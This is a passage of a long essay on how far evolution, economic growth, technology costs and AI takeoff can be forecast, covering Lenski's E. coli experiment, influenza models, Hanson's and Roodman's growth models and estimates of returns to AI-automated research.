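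Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, sequenced 29 strains to work out how the bacteria had gained the ability to grow on citrate. The bacteria already had a gene for a citrate transporter, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and put one copy of the gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. When the researchers built this arrangement into a strain from the same population, the modified strain took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, and then grew erratically. Because the laboratory moved the bacteria to a new flask every 24 hours during the experiment, the ability became useful only after further mutations, including extra copies of the new arrangement.

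Some of the groundwork was first useful for a different reason. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, one earlier mutation changed the enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell. This helped the bacteria grow on acetate, and it later helped save the first citrate users from extinction. When the mutation appeared, an observer would have had little reason to expect that its carriers' descendants would live on the citrate in the flask.

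A population's history can also affect how it evolves later without changing anything that a routine test measures. *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance* describes strains from another of the twelve populations. All but one were as resistant to the antibiotic tetracycline as their ancestor, but when exposed to it, strains from generation 2,000 onwards were less able to evolve further resistance.

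Critics think the citrate story exaggerates the importance of history. Scott Minnich, Carolyn Hovde and a colleague reported in 2016 that direct selection produced citrate-using *E. coli* within 100 generations. However, Minnich and Hovde acknowledge in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) that no further population in Lenski's experiment had evolved the ability after another 20 years. Both results can be right, because a trait may be much easier to predict when bacteria badly need it than when they can manage without it.

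### Forecasting influenza

Lenski's laboratory keeps conditions in the flasks the same from day to day. Influenza viruses face changing conditions, because people become immune to the strains that recently infected them. Vaccine makers have to choose strains months before flu season, so they need forecasts.

In 2014, Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a fitness model that uses measurable traits to estimate how fast each group of strains will grow. To make a forecast, they multiply each group's present share by its expected growth and then rescale the shares to add up to 100%. Suppose a strain causes 10% of infections and is expected to grow three times as much as the rest by next season. Its forecast share is 3 × 10 / (3 × 10 + 90), or 25%.

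*Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees* compared this method with one that uses only the shape of the virus's family tree. Both used data up to February to pick a strain close to the viruses that would circulate in October. The two methods were about equally accurate and made very similar predictions from year to year.

Later tests were less encouraging. *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* found that a standard score based on the viruses' family tree did not seem to predict whether a particular mutation would take over. The score could still be used to pick strains close to the future population, because high-scoring strains tend to be near the average of the present one. This is another case of predicting a rough outcome without the steps, but much of the success comes from next year's viruses resembling this year's.

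A model can also perform better on the data used to choose it than on new data. *Integrating genotypes and phenotypes improves long-term forecasts of seasonal influenza A/H3N2 evolution* measured the error of year-ahead forecasts in amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Adding the family-tree score to a simple model that penalises harmful mutations reduced the error by about 0.7 amino acids on the data used to choose between models, but increased it by about 1.2 on data set aside for a final test. A different combination, which added laboratory measurements of how well the virus escapes existing immunity, kept its advantage on the test data.

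Longer forecasts are also less accurate. *Early prediction of antigenic transitions for influenza A/H3N2* used simulated epidemics to follow 2,846 groups of strains that look similar to the immune system. About 80% were still circulating after three months and 48% after a year. The longer the forecast, the more the models underestimated the groups that would become common, which are the ones vaccine makers care about.

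### What foresight changes

With a constant environment and enough past data, a forecaster can predict a population's average fitness years ahead without knowing which mutations will produce it. So an outcome can be predictable without its steps even when no intelligent agent is involved. Averaging helps, as it does in predicting the total of ten dice. But the forecaster needs measurements from thousands of generations to fit the curve, while a passenger who knows his friend's goal can predict where the friend will drive them, even on their first trip together.

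Natural selection and human planning are both optimization processes, but Yudkowsky, in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, objects when people call both of them "evolutionary", because only planning can look ahead. (A reader objected that human evolution was never entirely blind, since creatures with some foresight made many of the choices that shaped it.)

Foresight lets an agent cross what biologists call a fitness valley, a series of changes that is harmful before it becomes useful. Suppose the first change slows a bacterium's growth by 5%. While its neighbours double 100 times, which takes about 15 days in Lenski's flasks, the mutant's descendants double only 95 times, so the ratio of mutants to neighbours falls to 1/32 of its starting value. Mutants sometimes survive such a valley by luck, or because conditions change, but selection works against them until the changes become useful.

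An engineer can tolerate a useless intermediate stage because she expects the finished product to work. In 1998, ten years before Blount and his colleagues published their replays, another group gave *E. coli* many copies of its own citrate transporter gene, and the bacteria grew on citrate with oxygen present. Anyone who knew the engineer's goal and knew that extra copies of the gene would work could have predicted this result much more confidently than the outcome in any of Lenski's flasks.

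An agent's ability to cross valleys therefore helps a forecaster who knows its goal, because the outcome no longer depends on every step being useful by itself. It hinders a forecaster who is extending a trend, since the agent may suddenly depart from it. It also makes outcomes harder to rule out. No large animal moves on wheels, perhaps because half a wheel is useless to it, but this would have been a poor reason to predict that people would never build carts.

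Foresight also lets an agent change its goals, which makes it harder for almost anyone to predict. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks can't decide to value something other than growth. Natural selection shaped human desires through their effect on how many children survived, but people learned that sex leads to children and invented reliable contraception. A biologist in 1800 who expected richer and healthier populations to have ever larger families would have been badly wrong. Selection on influenza also changes as people become immune, but virologists can track that by testing blood for antibodies, whereas they have no comparable test for whether someone is about to change their mind.

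## How far economic growth and technology trends can be predicted

An economy's total output is often steadier than the fortunes of any one firm, even though the people in it, unlike bacteria in a flask, plan ahead and change their minds. Hanson points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003. No single technology changed it much, although those years brought jet airliners, computers and the internet.

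### Forecasting without knowing the plans

Averaging explains some of this steadiness. Suppose an economy has 10,000 firms of equal size, and each firm's output typically rises or falls by 20% a year, independently of the others. Most of these changes cancel out, so total output varies by only about 0.2% (20% divided by the square root of 10,000).

Hanson applies similar reasoning to technology. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a huge improvement in one of them makes the whole tractor only slightly better. Larger systems should improve more smoothly, and the world economy is the largest system people have made.

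Budgets also limit what people can buy, whatever their preferences. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that even shoppers who choose at random will buy less of something when its price rises. Suppose each shopper has £10 and spends a random share of it on apples. On average they spend £5, which buys ten apples at 50p each but only five at £1.

Competition does something similar to firms. If a loaf costs £2 to make, a bakery that charges £1 will run out of money, and one that charges £5 will lose its customers to cheaper bakeries. A forecaster can therefore expect loaves to cost a little over £2 without knowing any baker's plans. Armen Alchian, another economist, argued in 1950 that such forecasts work even if the bakers don't understand their own costs, because only those who happen to charge a workable price stay in business.

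Averaging no longer smooths out individual changes when a few actors are very large. If one firm produces a tenth of all output, a 20% change in its production moves the total by 2%, ten times the usual variation from 10,000 small firms. Xavier Gabaix estimated in 2011 that the separate ups and downs of the 100 largest American firms explain about a third of the variation in US output growth.

It also fails when the same shock hits everyone. In April 2019, the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.6% in 2020. Instead, the economy shrank by about 3% because of the pandemic, and the number of firms made no difference.

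New technology changes which kinds of work pay well, and this makes competition a less useful guide for forecasting. Mass-produced cars raised the pay of machinists and lowered that of saddle makers. A forecaster in 1900 could have relied on competition to keep the price of a saddle close to its cost, but she couldn't have used it to predict how few saddles people would soon want.

A takeoff could bring all three problems at once. A few companies might build the leading AI systems, and thousands of businesses might use copies of the same system. The copies would tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, so their errors wouldn't cancel out.

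### Growth over decades

Good and bad years partly cancel out, so average growth over 75 years should be easier to predict than average growth over 10. But the underlying growth rate is also more likely to change over 75 years, which makes the average harder to predict.

If yearly growth varies around a fixed rate with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the standard deviation of average growth is about 0.6 points over 10 years and 0.2 points over 75. If the underlying rate also typically drifts up or down by 0.2 points each year, these figures become 0.7 and 1.0, so the 75-year average is harder to predict than the 10-year one.

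Economists have too little history to know for certain whether the underlying rate is fixed, drifts, or slowly returns to an average. In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, Müller and Watson (2016) therefore construct forecast ranges that should be reliable in all three cases. They apply the method to US growth per person and other measures over periods of 10 to 75 years.

*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) estimates that world output per person will grow by a median of 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Small differences in the growth rate compound over 90 years. At 2.1%, people in 2100 would be about 6.5 times as rich as in 2010. They would be 2.4 times as rich if growth were one standard deviation lower, and 17 times as rich if it were one standard deviation higher.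 If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a one in three chance that the result falls outside that range. The paper's survey of experts and its statistical model both gave much more uncertainty than studies of climate change had assumed.

### The cost of technology

Individual technologies provide a better test because there are many of them. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

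log(cost next year) = log(cost this year) + drift + shock

Using logarithms turns a constant percentage change into a constant step. The drift is the average step, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shocks add up, so an unusually expensive year raises the forecast for every later year. By contrast, a forecaster who fits a straight line through the whole history assumes that costs will soon return to the line.

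To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the variance of the error after τ years is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the drift, since a mistake about the yearly change is repeated every year. After m years, this second source of error is the larger one. (They also multiply the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3), because K is itself an estimate.)

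They tested the formula on historical data. For each technology, they used six years of data to forecast costs in later years, then moved forward a year and repeated this. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size.

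The likely reason is that unusually good years tend to follow one another, and so do bad ones. When Farmer and Lafond added a correlation between successive shocks, the model matched the errors well at almost every horizon. They chose the strength of the correlation to get this match, so matching the overall size of the errors wasn't an independent test of the model. But they could adjust only that one number, and it had to work for 20 horizons.

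The choice of technologies probably makes the record look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and kept those whose costs had clearly fallen over the full period of their data. Someone forecasting at the start of that period couldn't have known which technologies would qualify. The 13 they left out include nuclear power, which became more expensive. Most of the remaining 53 are chemicals, so the sample tells us less about other kinds of technology.

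Their forecast for solar panels shows how the method works. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10, or about 10% a year, and a K of 0.15. Their full formula, including the correlation between shocks, gives these forecasts in 2013 dollars:

| Year | Median cost per watt | Range with about a two-thirds chance | Chance that panels are cheaper than in 2013 |
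|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.64–$0.86 | 74% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.31–$0.80 | 86% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15–$0.62 | 92% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05–$0.42 | 95% |

A forecast of the logarithm of panel cost is about 2.8 bits more uncertain for 2030 than for 2014. But the forecaster is more confident that panels will be below their 2013 cost in 2030 than in 2014, because the trend will have had more time to outweigh the shocks.

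Knowing the plans doesn't always improve forecasts. For several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable. The cost of milk fell by about 2% a year, with yearly shocks of about the same size. The cost of DNA sequencing fell much faster, and its yearly shocks were about 40 times as large as milk's. If AI progress follows this pattern, the pace of a faster takeoff would be harder to predict.

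An alternative method, Wright's law, assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than extending the trend over time, and that the two methods usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. This makes sense if production grows at a steady rate, because both methods then forecast a steady fall in cost. Their forecasts would differ in a takeoff, when AI systems might suddenly increase production greatly, and past data can't easily show which method would be right in that case.

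Moore's law is an unusual case, because chipmakers also used it as a target when planning their work.

### Hanson's growth modes

Extending a trend assumes that it won't break, but some economists have looked for a pattern in the breaks. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes economic history as a series of modes, each with its own steady growth rate. It uses 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. For most of that period, these are effectively estimates of population, since people lived close to subsistence and output per person barely changed.

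In the version of the model he prefers, transitions between modes can be sudden or gradual:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed relative to the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140 times |

The mode before foraging is the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. The date for industry looks odd because, in the model, industrialisation is a long transition that was only half finished in 2020. The unfinished transition is also why the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, rather than every 6.3 years.

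If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the three factors in the table, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's method gives several dates for the transition, depending on how he measures the length of a mode. Two of them, 1976 and 1996, had already passed, and the others range from 2067 to 2120.

He thought the most plausible cause was machines that could replace human labour, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. An improvement in one small industry couldn't speed up the whole economy nearly as much. But he forecast the pace from the pattern in past growth, and the forecast doesn't depend on how such machines would work.

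Hanson checked the model by fitting it only to data up to 1900. A simpler version, which adds four exponential curves together, predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the transition to industry 40 years too late, although it estimated almost the same doubling time. He concluded that the model predicts growth rates better than dates. But the industrial revolution was well under way by 1900, so this check doesn't test whether the model can predict a new growth mode.

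The model has been less accurate since. With the numbers in the table, world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled, according to figures in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020).

In *Testing My Growth Model* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson later looked for evidence from much earlier periods. His model implies that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was established, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites stone-tipped spears from long before that supposed revolution and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that resembles much later farming villages. These finds count against a sudden change, but they would also fit continuously accelerating growth.

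### Roodman's accelerating economy

In Roodman's model of such a history, the percentage growth of world output over a short period combines a part that can rise with the size of the economy and random shocks, which represent events such as the Black Death. In exponential growth, by contrast, the percentage growth rate stays the same as the economy gets larger.

The reason to expect growth to accelerate is that many people can use the same idea at once. In Roodman's example, an economy that doubles its labour and other inputs doubles its output. If it also doubles its technology, the same labour and other inputs produce twice as much, so output quadruples. The economy can then invest four times as much as before. This lets it triple every input, including technology, in the next generation, which multiplies output by nine.

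Growth that keeps accelerating in this way reaches infinity on a definite date. If the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, all the doublings together take less than 67 years, however many there are. No real economy can become infinitely large. The economist Robert Solow had avoided the problem by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the size of the economy. That assumption produces steady growth but doesn't explain where technology comes from.

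Roodman fitted his model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and then simulated 10,000 possible histories. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. Projected forward from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The revised paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), still gives a median of 2047.

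The range allows for random shocks and for uncertainty about the numbers in the model, but not for the possibility that the model itself is wrong. The starting point also makes a large difference. Among 20 simulated histories that began in 10,000 BC, one exploded by 3000 BC, while others had not done so by AD 5000. Someone in 10,000 BC who knew the model was right would have been almost certain of an eventual explosion but would have had little idea when it would happen.

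To find out how surprising the industrial revolution was, Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and used it to forecast 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast. One result in ten should be at least this far from the middle in either direction, so this result isn't very surprising by itself. But output was above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913 too, even though he refitted the model each time to include the previous date. The four most recent figures, all since 1990, were unusually low. These runs of high and low results suggest that the model misses something about both the industrial revolution and recent growth.

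Earlier forecasts of this kind have failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Hanson fitted a similar curve to world output, and it reached infinity in 2004. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) puts the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years.

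Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He takes his result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse. When he added natural resources to a related model, explosive growth used them up and output crashed. So even whether a model predicts lasting growth or collapse depends on what it includes.

### What three transitions can support

Three past transitions are a very small sample, and the first, from growing brains to foraging, wasn't a change in an economy. But if the speed-ups, measured by how many times the doubling time halved, are treated as independent draws from a single bell curve, Hanson's preferred model gives a standard 95% range for the next doubling time of about four days to seven weeks. His simpler model fits the history almost as well but divides it into different modes, and the same calculation gives a range of about three hours to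 480 years. The "two weeks" estimate therefore looks precise mostly because of the choice of what counts as a transition.

Hanson's own estimates have also changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. By December 2000, he thought the evidence weakly suggested one "measured in days, not years", and in 2008 he gave a week to a month.

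Someone applying his method in 1700, when only two transitions had happened, would have expected output to double every four to six years in the next growth mode. The world economy later came to double about every 15 years. That would have been an impressive forecast, given that output had been doubling every nine centuries. But if she had expected farming to last for as many doublings as foraging, she would have dated the next transition to after AD 3000.

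The early data are also poor. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubts that advanced mathematics adds much to informal argument when the estimates are so bad. He also warns that a forecaster who doesn't model the errors can fit any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, by treating whatever doesn't fit as error.

Past growth gives some reason not to assume that growth will stay steady. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but that growth in world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear which of the two records should guide a forecast. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that Hanson's and Roodman's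 models both imply a dramatic acceleration this century. Both models rely on much the same history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be. The Cold Takes essay also sees no strong reason to think growth modes follow a regular pattern, and calls Hanson's extrapolation a best guess.

Forecasters who consider AI directly disagree even more widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects scenarios that range from a total gain of 1.25% over ten years to growth that climbs to 18% a year by 2045. It also quotes Yudkowsky, who expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If he is right, extending the trend would give good forecasts until then but would not predict the catastrophe.

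## How takeoff forecasts represent the intelligence that drives progress

Hanson uses his growth modes to forecast the next acceleration from the sizes of earlier ones, regardless of what caused them. When he and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in 2008, Yudkowsky replied that the cause matters most. He thought people who extend historical curves should plot what an optimizer has produced against the effort that went into it, instead of against time.

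The two graphs look alike only while the optimizer stays the same. Yudkowsky expected them to diverge if an AI could rewrite its own design and was capable enough to begin with. A weak AI would make little or no progress, like a chimpanzee trying to redesign its own brain.

### Hanson's test

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson tried to test this view against history. He read Yudkowsky as predicting that deeper innovations cause larger accelerations. The largest should come from a new kind of optimizer, such as natural selection, human brains with culture, or a self-redesigning AI. Changes to how an existing optimizer works, like sex in evolution or writing and science in human history, should have smaller effects, and ordinary inventions should matter least.

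The fossil record doesn't fit this ranking very well. Hanson listed five dramatic events, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of them changed how evolution works, and none introduced a new optimizer. He also thought the arrival of human culture was barely noticeable in comparison. Readers reasonably objected that large mammals disappeared from North America at about the time people arrived, and that nothing older than humans left pottery behind. Hanson didn't expect a close match, because the record is so patchy.

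His evidence from human history is better. If the ranking were right, the emergence of humans should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three speed-ups were similar in size. Hanson also doubted that writing and science caused the later two. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help much with growing food. Scientific thinking appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support. If he is right, an AI that can change its own design may still lack the wisdom to improve it.

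Hanson added that he was using well-tested ideas from social science, while Yudkowsky's theory was new and untested, so anyone who didn't yet accept the theory could reasonably rely on Hanson's estimates. This is a fair objection to Yudkowsky's reading of history, but it can't settle the question about AI, because no optimizer in Hanson's data could redesign itself thoroughly.

### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky gave his best reply later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago rackets court in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite bricks. The reaction would keep growing only if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to, was above 1. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. His team then pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages.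 The neutron level rose and flattened out after each pull, until Fermi announced that after the next one it would keep rising. The level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

Someone who had seen only the graph of neutron levels would have expected another plateau, and couldn't have told from the graph why the growth was so slow. In that pile, k was 1.0006 and a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

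Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands minds as well as Fermi understood uranium, so nobody can calculate when an AI would pass the equivalent point. He suggests a rougher question, which is how much thinking ability an AI gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He calls this gain the returns on cognitive reinvestment. If the returns are poor, progress fizzles, and millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one would. If an AI gains about as much as it puts in, the economy speeds up gradually. If the returns are high and fast, a single AI might leave everyone else behind.

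He bases his argument for high returns partly on human ancestry. Each improvement in hominid brains doesn't seem to have taken exponentially more time to evolve, even though those brains couldn't redesign themselves. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. The evidence is also about brains, and the returns on improving software might be quite different.

### Christiano's case for smooth trends

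The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a different case against Yudkowsky in a 2018 essay and in long written exchanges in 2021. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, which would already be transforming the economy. New technologies usually start out too crude to matter much, and by the time they matter, a whole industry is improving them in small steps.

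Yudkowsky answers that nearly the same technology can have very different effects. An hour before Fermi's pile went critical, it was almost critical but couldn't have produced much power. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but haven't had a tenth of our impact on the world. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas companies work hard to make AI systems useful, so the usefulness of AI should rise more steadily.

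He also complained that Yudkowsky offered no short-term prediction that would show which of them was right. This is a problem for anyone who forecasts a sudden break, because until the break happens, the world may look just as it would if the trend were going to continue.

### How long each doubling takes

Later researchers have turned the question about returns into a number, r, which is how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If quality triples while cumulative effort also triples, r is 1. If quality triples while cumulative effort only doubles, r is about 1.6.

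Suppose AI systems do all the research and the amount of computing power is fixed. "Software quality" here means efficiency, so when it doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research. The time each doubling takes then follows in three steps:

1. To double software quality, the total effort so far has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
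2. After each doubling, twice as much AI labour is available, so the work goes twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

When r is 1, the extra work and the extra labour cancel out and progress is steady. Above 1 it accelerates, and below 1 it slows down. If the first doubling takes six months, the times are:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
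|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 9,000 years | about 290 million years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 148 months | 70 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 60 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months | 12 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 15 months | 3 days |

The lowest and highest values in the table, 0.4 and 3.6, are the ends of a range that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) cite in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, with a central estimate of 1.2. They also cite figures of 0.8 to 3.5 for several areas of AI software from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A forecaster who accepts the range of 0.4 to 3.6 can't say whether the first ten doublings would take 15 months or longer than recorded history.

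Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about 1,000. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in recent years a thousandfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) has been enough for a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They think software alone could provide about four such jumps before it reaches physical limits. They estimate a roughly 50% chance that software progress would accelerate once AI does the research, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

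The faster rows in the table are unrealistic because they leave out the time needed to train a new model, which Davidson and colleagues put at about three months. When r is 1.2, the seventh doubling takes three months and later ones take less. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving a model after its main training, or AI might find ways to train models faster. But a better training method can't improve an AI until the training has been run.

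If software progress stalls, AI could still speed up progress by designing better chips, or by building and running the factories that make them. These feedback loops are slower because it takes many months to put a new chip technology into production and years to build a factory. But Davidson and colleagues are more confident that these loops would accelerate progress, giving a probability of about 75% for software and chip design together and about 90% with chip production included. A robot workforce that can build everything it needs, including more robots, grows exponentially even without new ideas.

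A takeoff could be very likely to accelerate eventually and still have a very uncertain pace. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple simulation in which fully automating software research, and 5% of research in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years. As with Roodman's curve, infinite growth is impossible, so the result can only mean that the feedback outweighs diminishing returns until something outside the model stops it.

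### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and more cautious. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The research needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

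Research productivity can fall in this way even when r is well above 1. Over those 43 years, research effort on chips doubled about 4.2 times, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times, or once every two years. That makes r roughly 5, in line with the historical figure for hardware that Davidson and colleagues use. In a takeoff, better technology would also supply the extra researchers, which better chips mostly didn't do before.

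Thorstad's stronger point is that an intelligence explosion needs rapid growth to continue while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude, and many quantities grow quickly for a while and then level off. The table assumes that r stays the same. If r is 1.2 at first and falls below 1 after ten doublings, each later doubling takes longer than the last. Past estimates of r can't rule this out, since they come from a period when improvements were easier to find.

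Past research also had steadily growing computing power for experiments, whereas a takeoff driven only by software would have a fixed amount. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that many improvements in AI algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping until developers had more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they or their AI systems would have a reason to look for algorithms that help without more chips.

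### Whether the loop sustains itself now

The calculation with r assumes that AI already does all the research. At present people do much of it, so Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, try to estimate how strong the feedback is today. They ask whether progress in AI would keep accelerating if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. This requires:

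r × (gain in research effort per gain in capability) × (gain in capability per gain in algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many tests into one score. Ten times as much training compute has historically added about 15 points. If better algorithms help as much as more compute does, one point corresponds to a roughly 15% improvement in efficiency. They set r at 1, so research effort also has to rise by about 15% to produce that improvement. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

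To test whether the loop is strong enough to reach the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's Claude models. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, below the threshold of 15%, which would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop may be even weaker.

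However, the conclusion is sensitive to r. They get r = 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when improvements at every stage of training are included. With that figure and no other changes, r would be 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the same survey would suggest that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. Other evidence suggests a lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower.

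In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the researchers call the estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The loop is probably also getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over the past year and a half probably understates what one more point is worth now.

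Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose half of the computing power for training goes to a process that AI is good at improving, and half to one that it can't improve. If AI improves the first process until it needs almost no computing power, training becomes only about twice as efficient, and further progress depends on improving the second. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI progress might accelerate on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without AI improving nearly as much at the work that most of the economy depends on. A forecaster who correctly predicted the pace of AI research could then still badly misjudge its effect on the world.

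Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this sort of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. It expects AI models to become central to building their successors, but with more repetition and waste as more agents and computing power are added.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

All these calculations depend on an estimate of how much AI already helps, and estimates vary widely. In a 2025 study by METR, AI tools made experienced programmers slower. A later METR study found that programmers were between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code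 are a poor measure of research, especially when an AI writes them.

Besides writing code, AI researchers have to decide what to do next, and Anthropic has also compared its models with human researchers on these decisions. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours for a well-defined optimization problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

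The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses this kind of evidence to predict when AI will reach the level of an "automated coder", at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) subtracts 1 from the speedup that AI gives programmers and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that programmers are now twice as fast, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of 20 times. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that is around May 2028.

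If programmers are only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030. So a large disagreement about the present speedup moves the date by only about two years. The forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time. If that is ten months instead of five, his own estimate moves from 2028 to early 2030. Much of the evidence for the doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff.

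### Research labour without goals

None of these calculations represents the AI's goals. They include the AI only as a quantity of labour, and the result would be the same if people, or a process without goals, produced the better algorithms. The forecasts use past returns to predict the pace of progress, much as Lenski's power law predicted the fitness of bacteria without representing any purpose.

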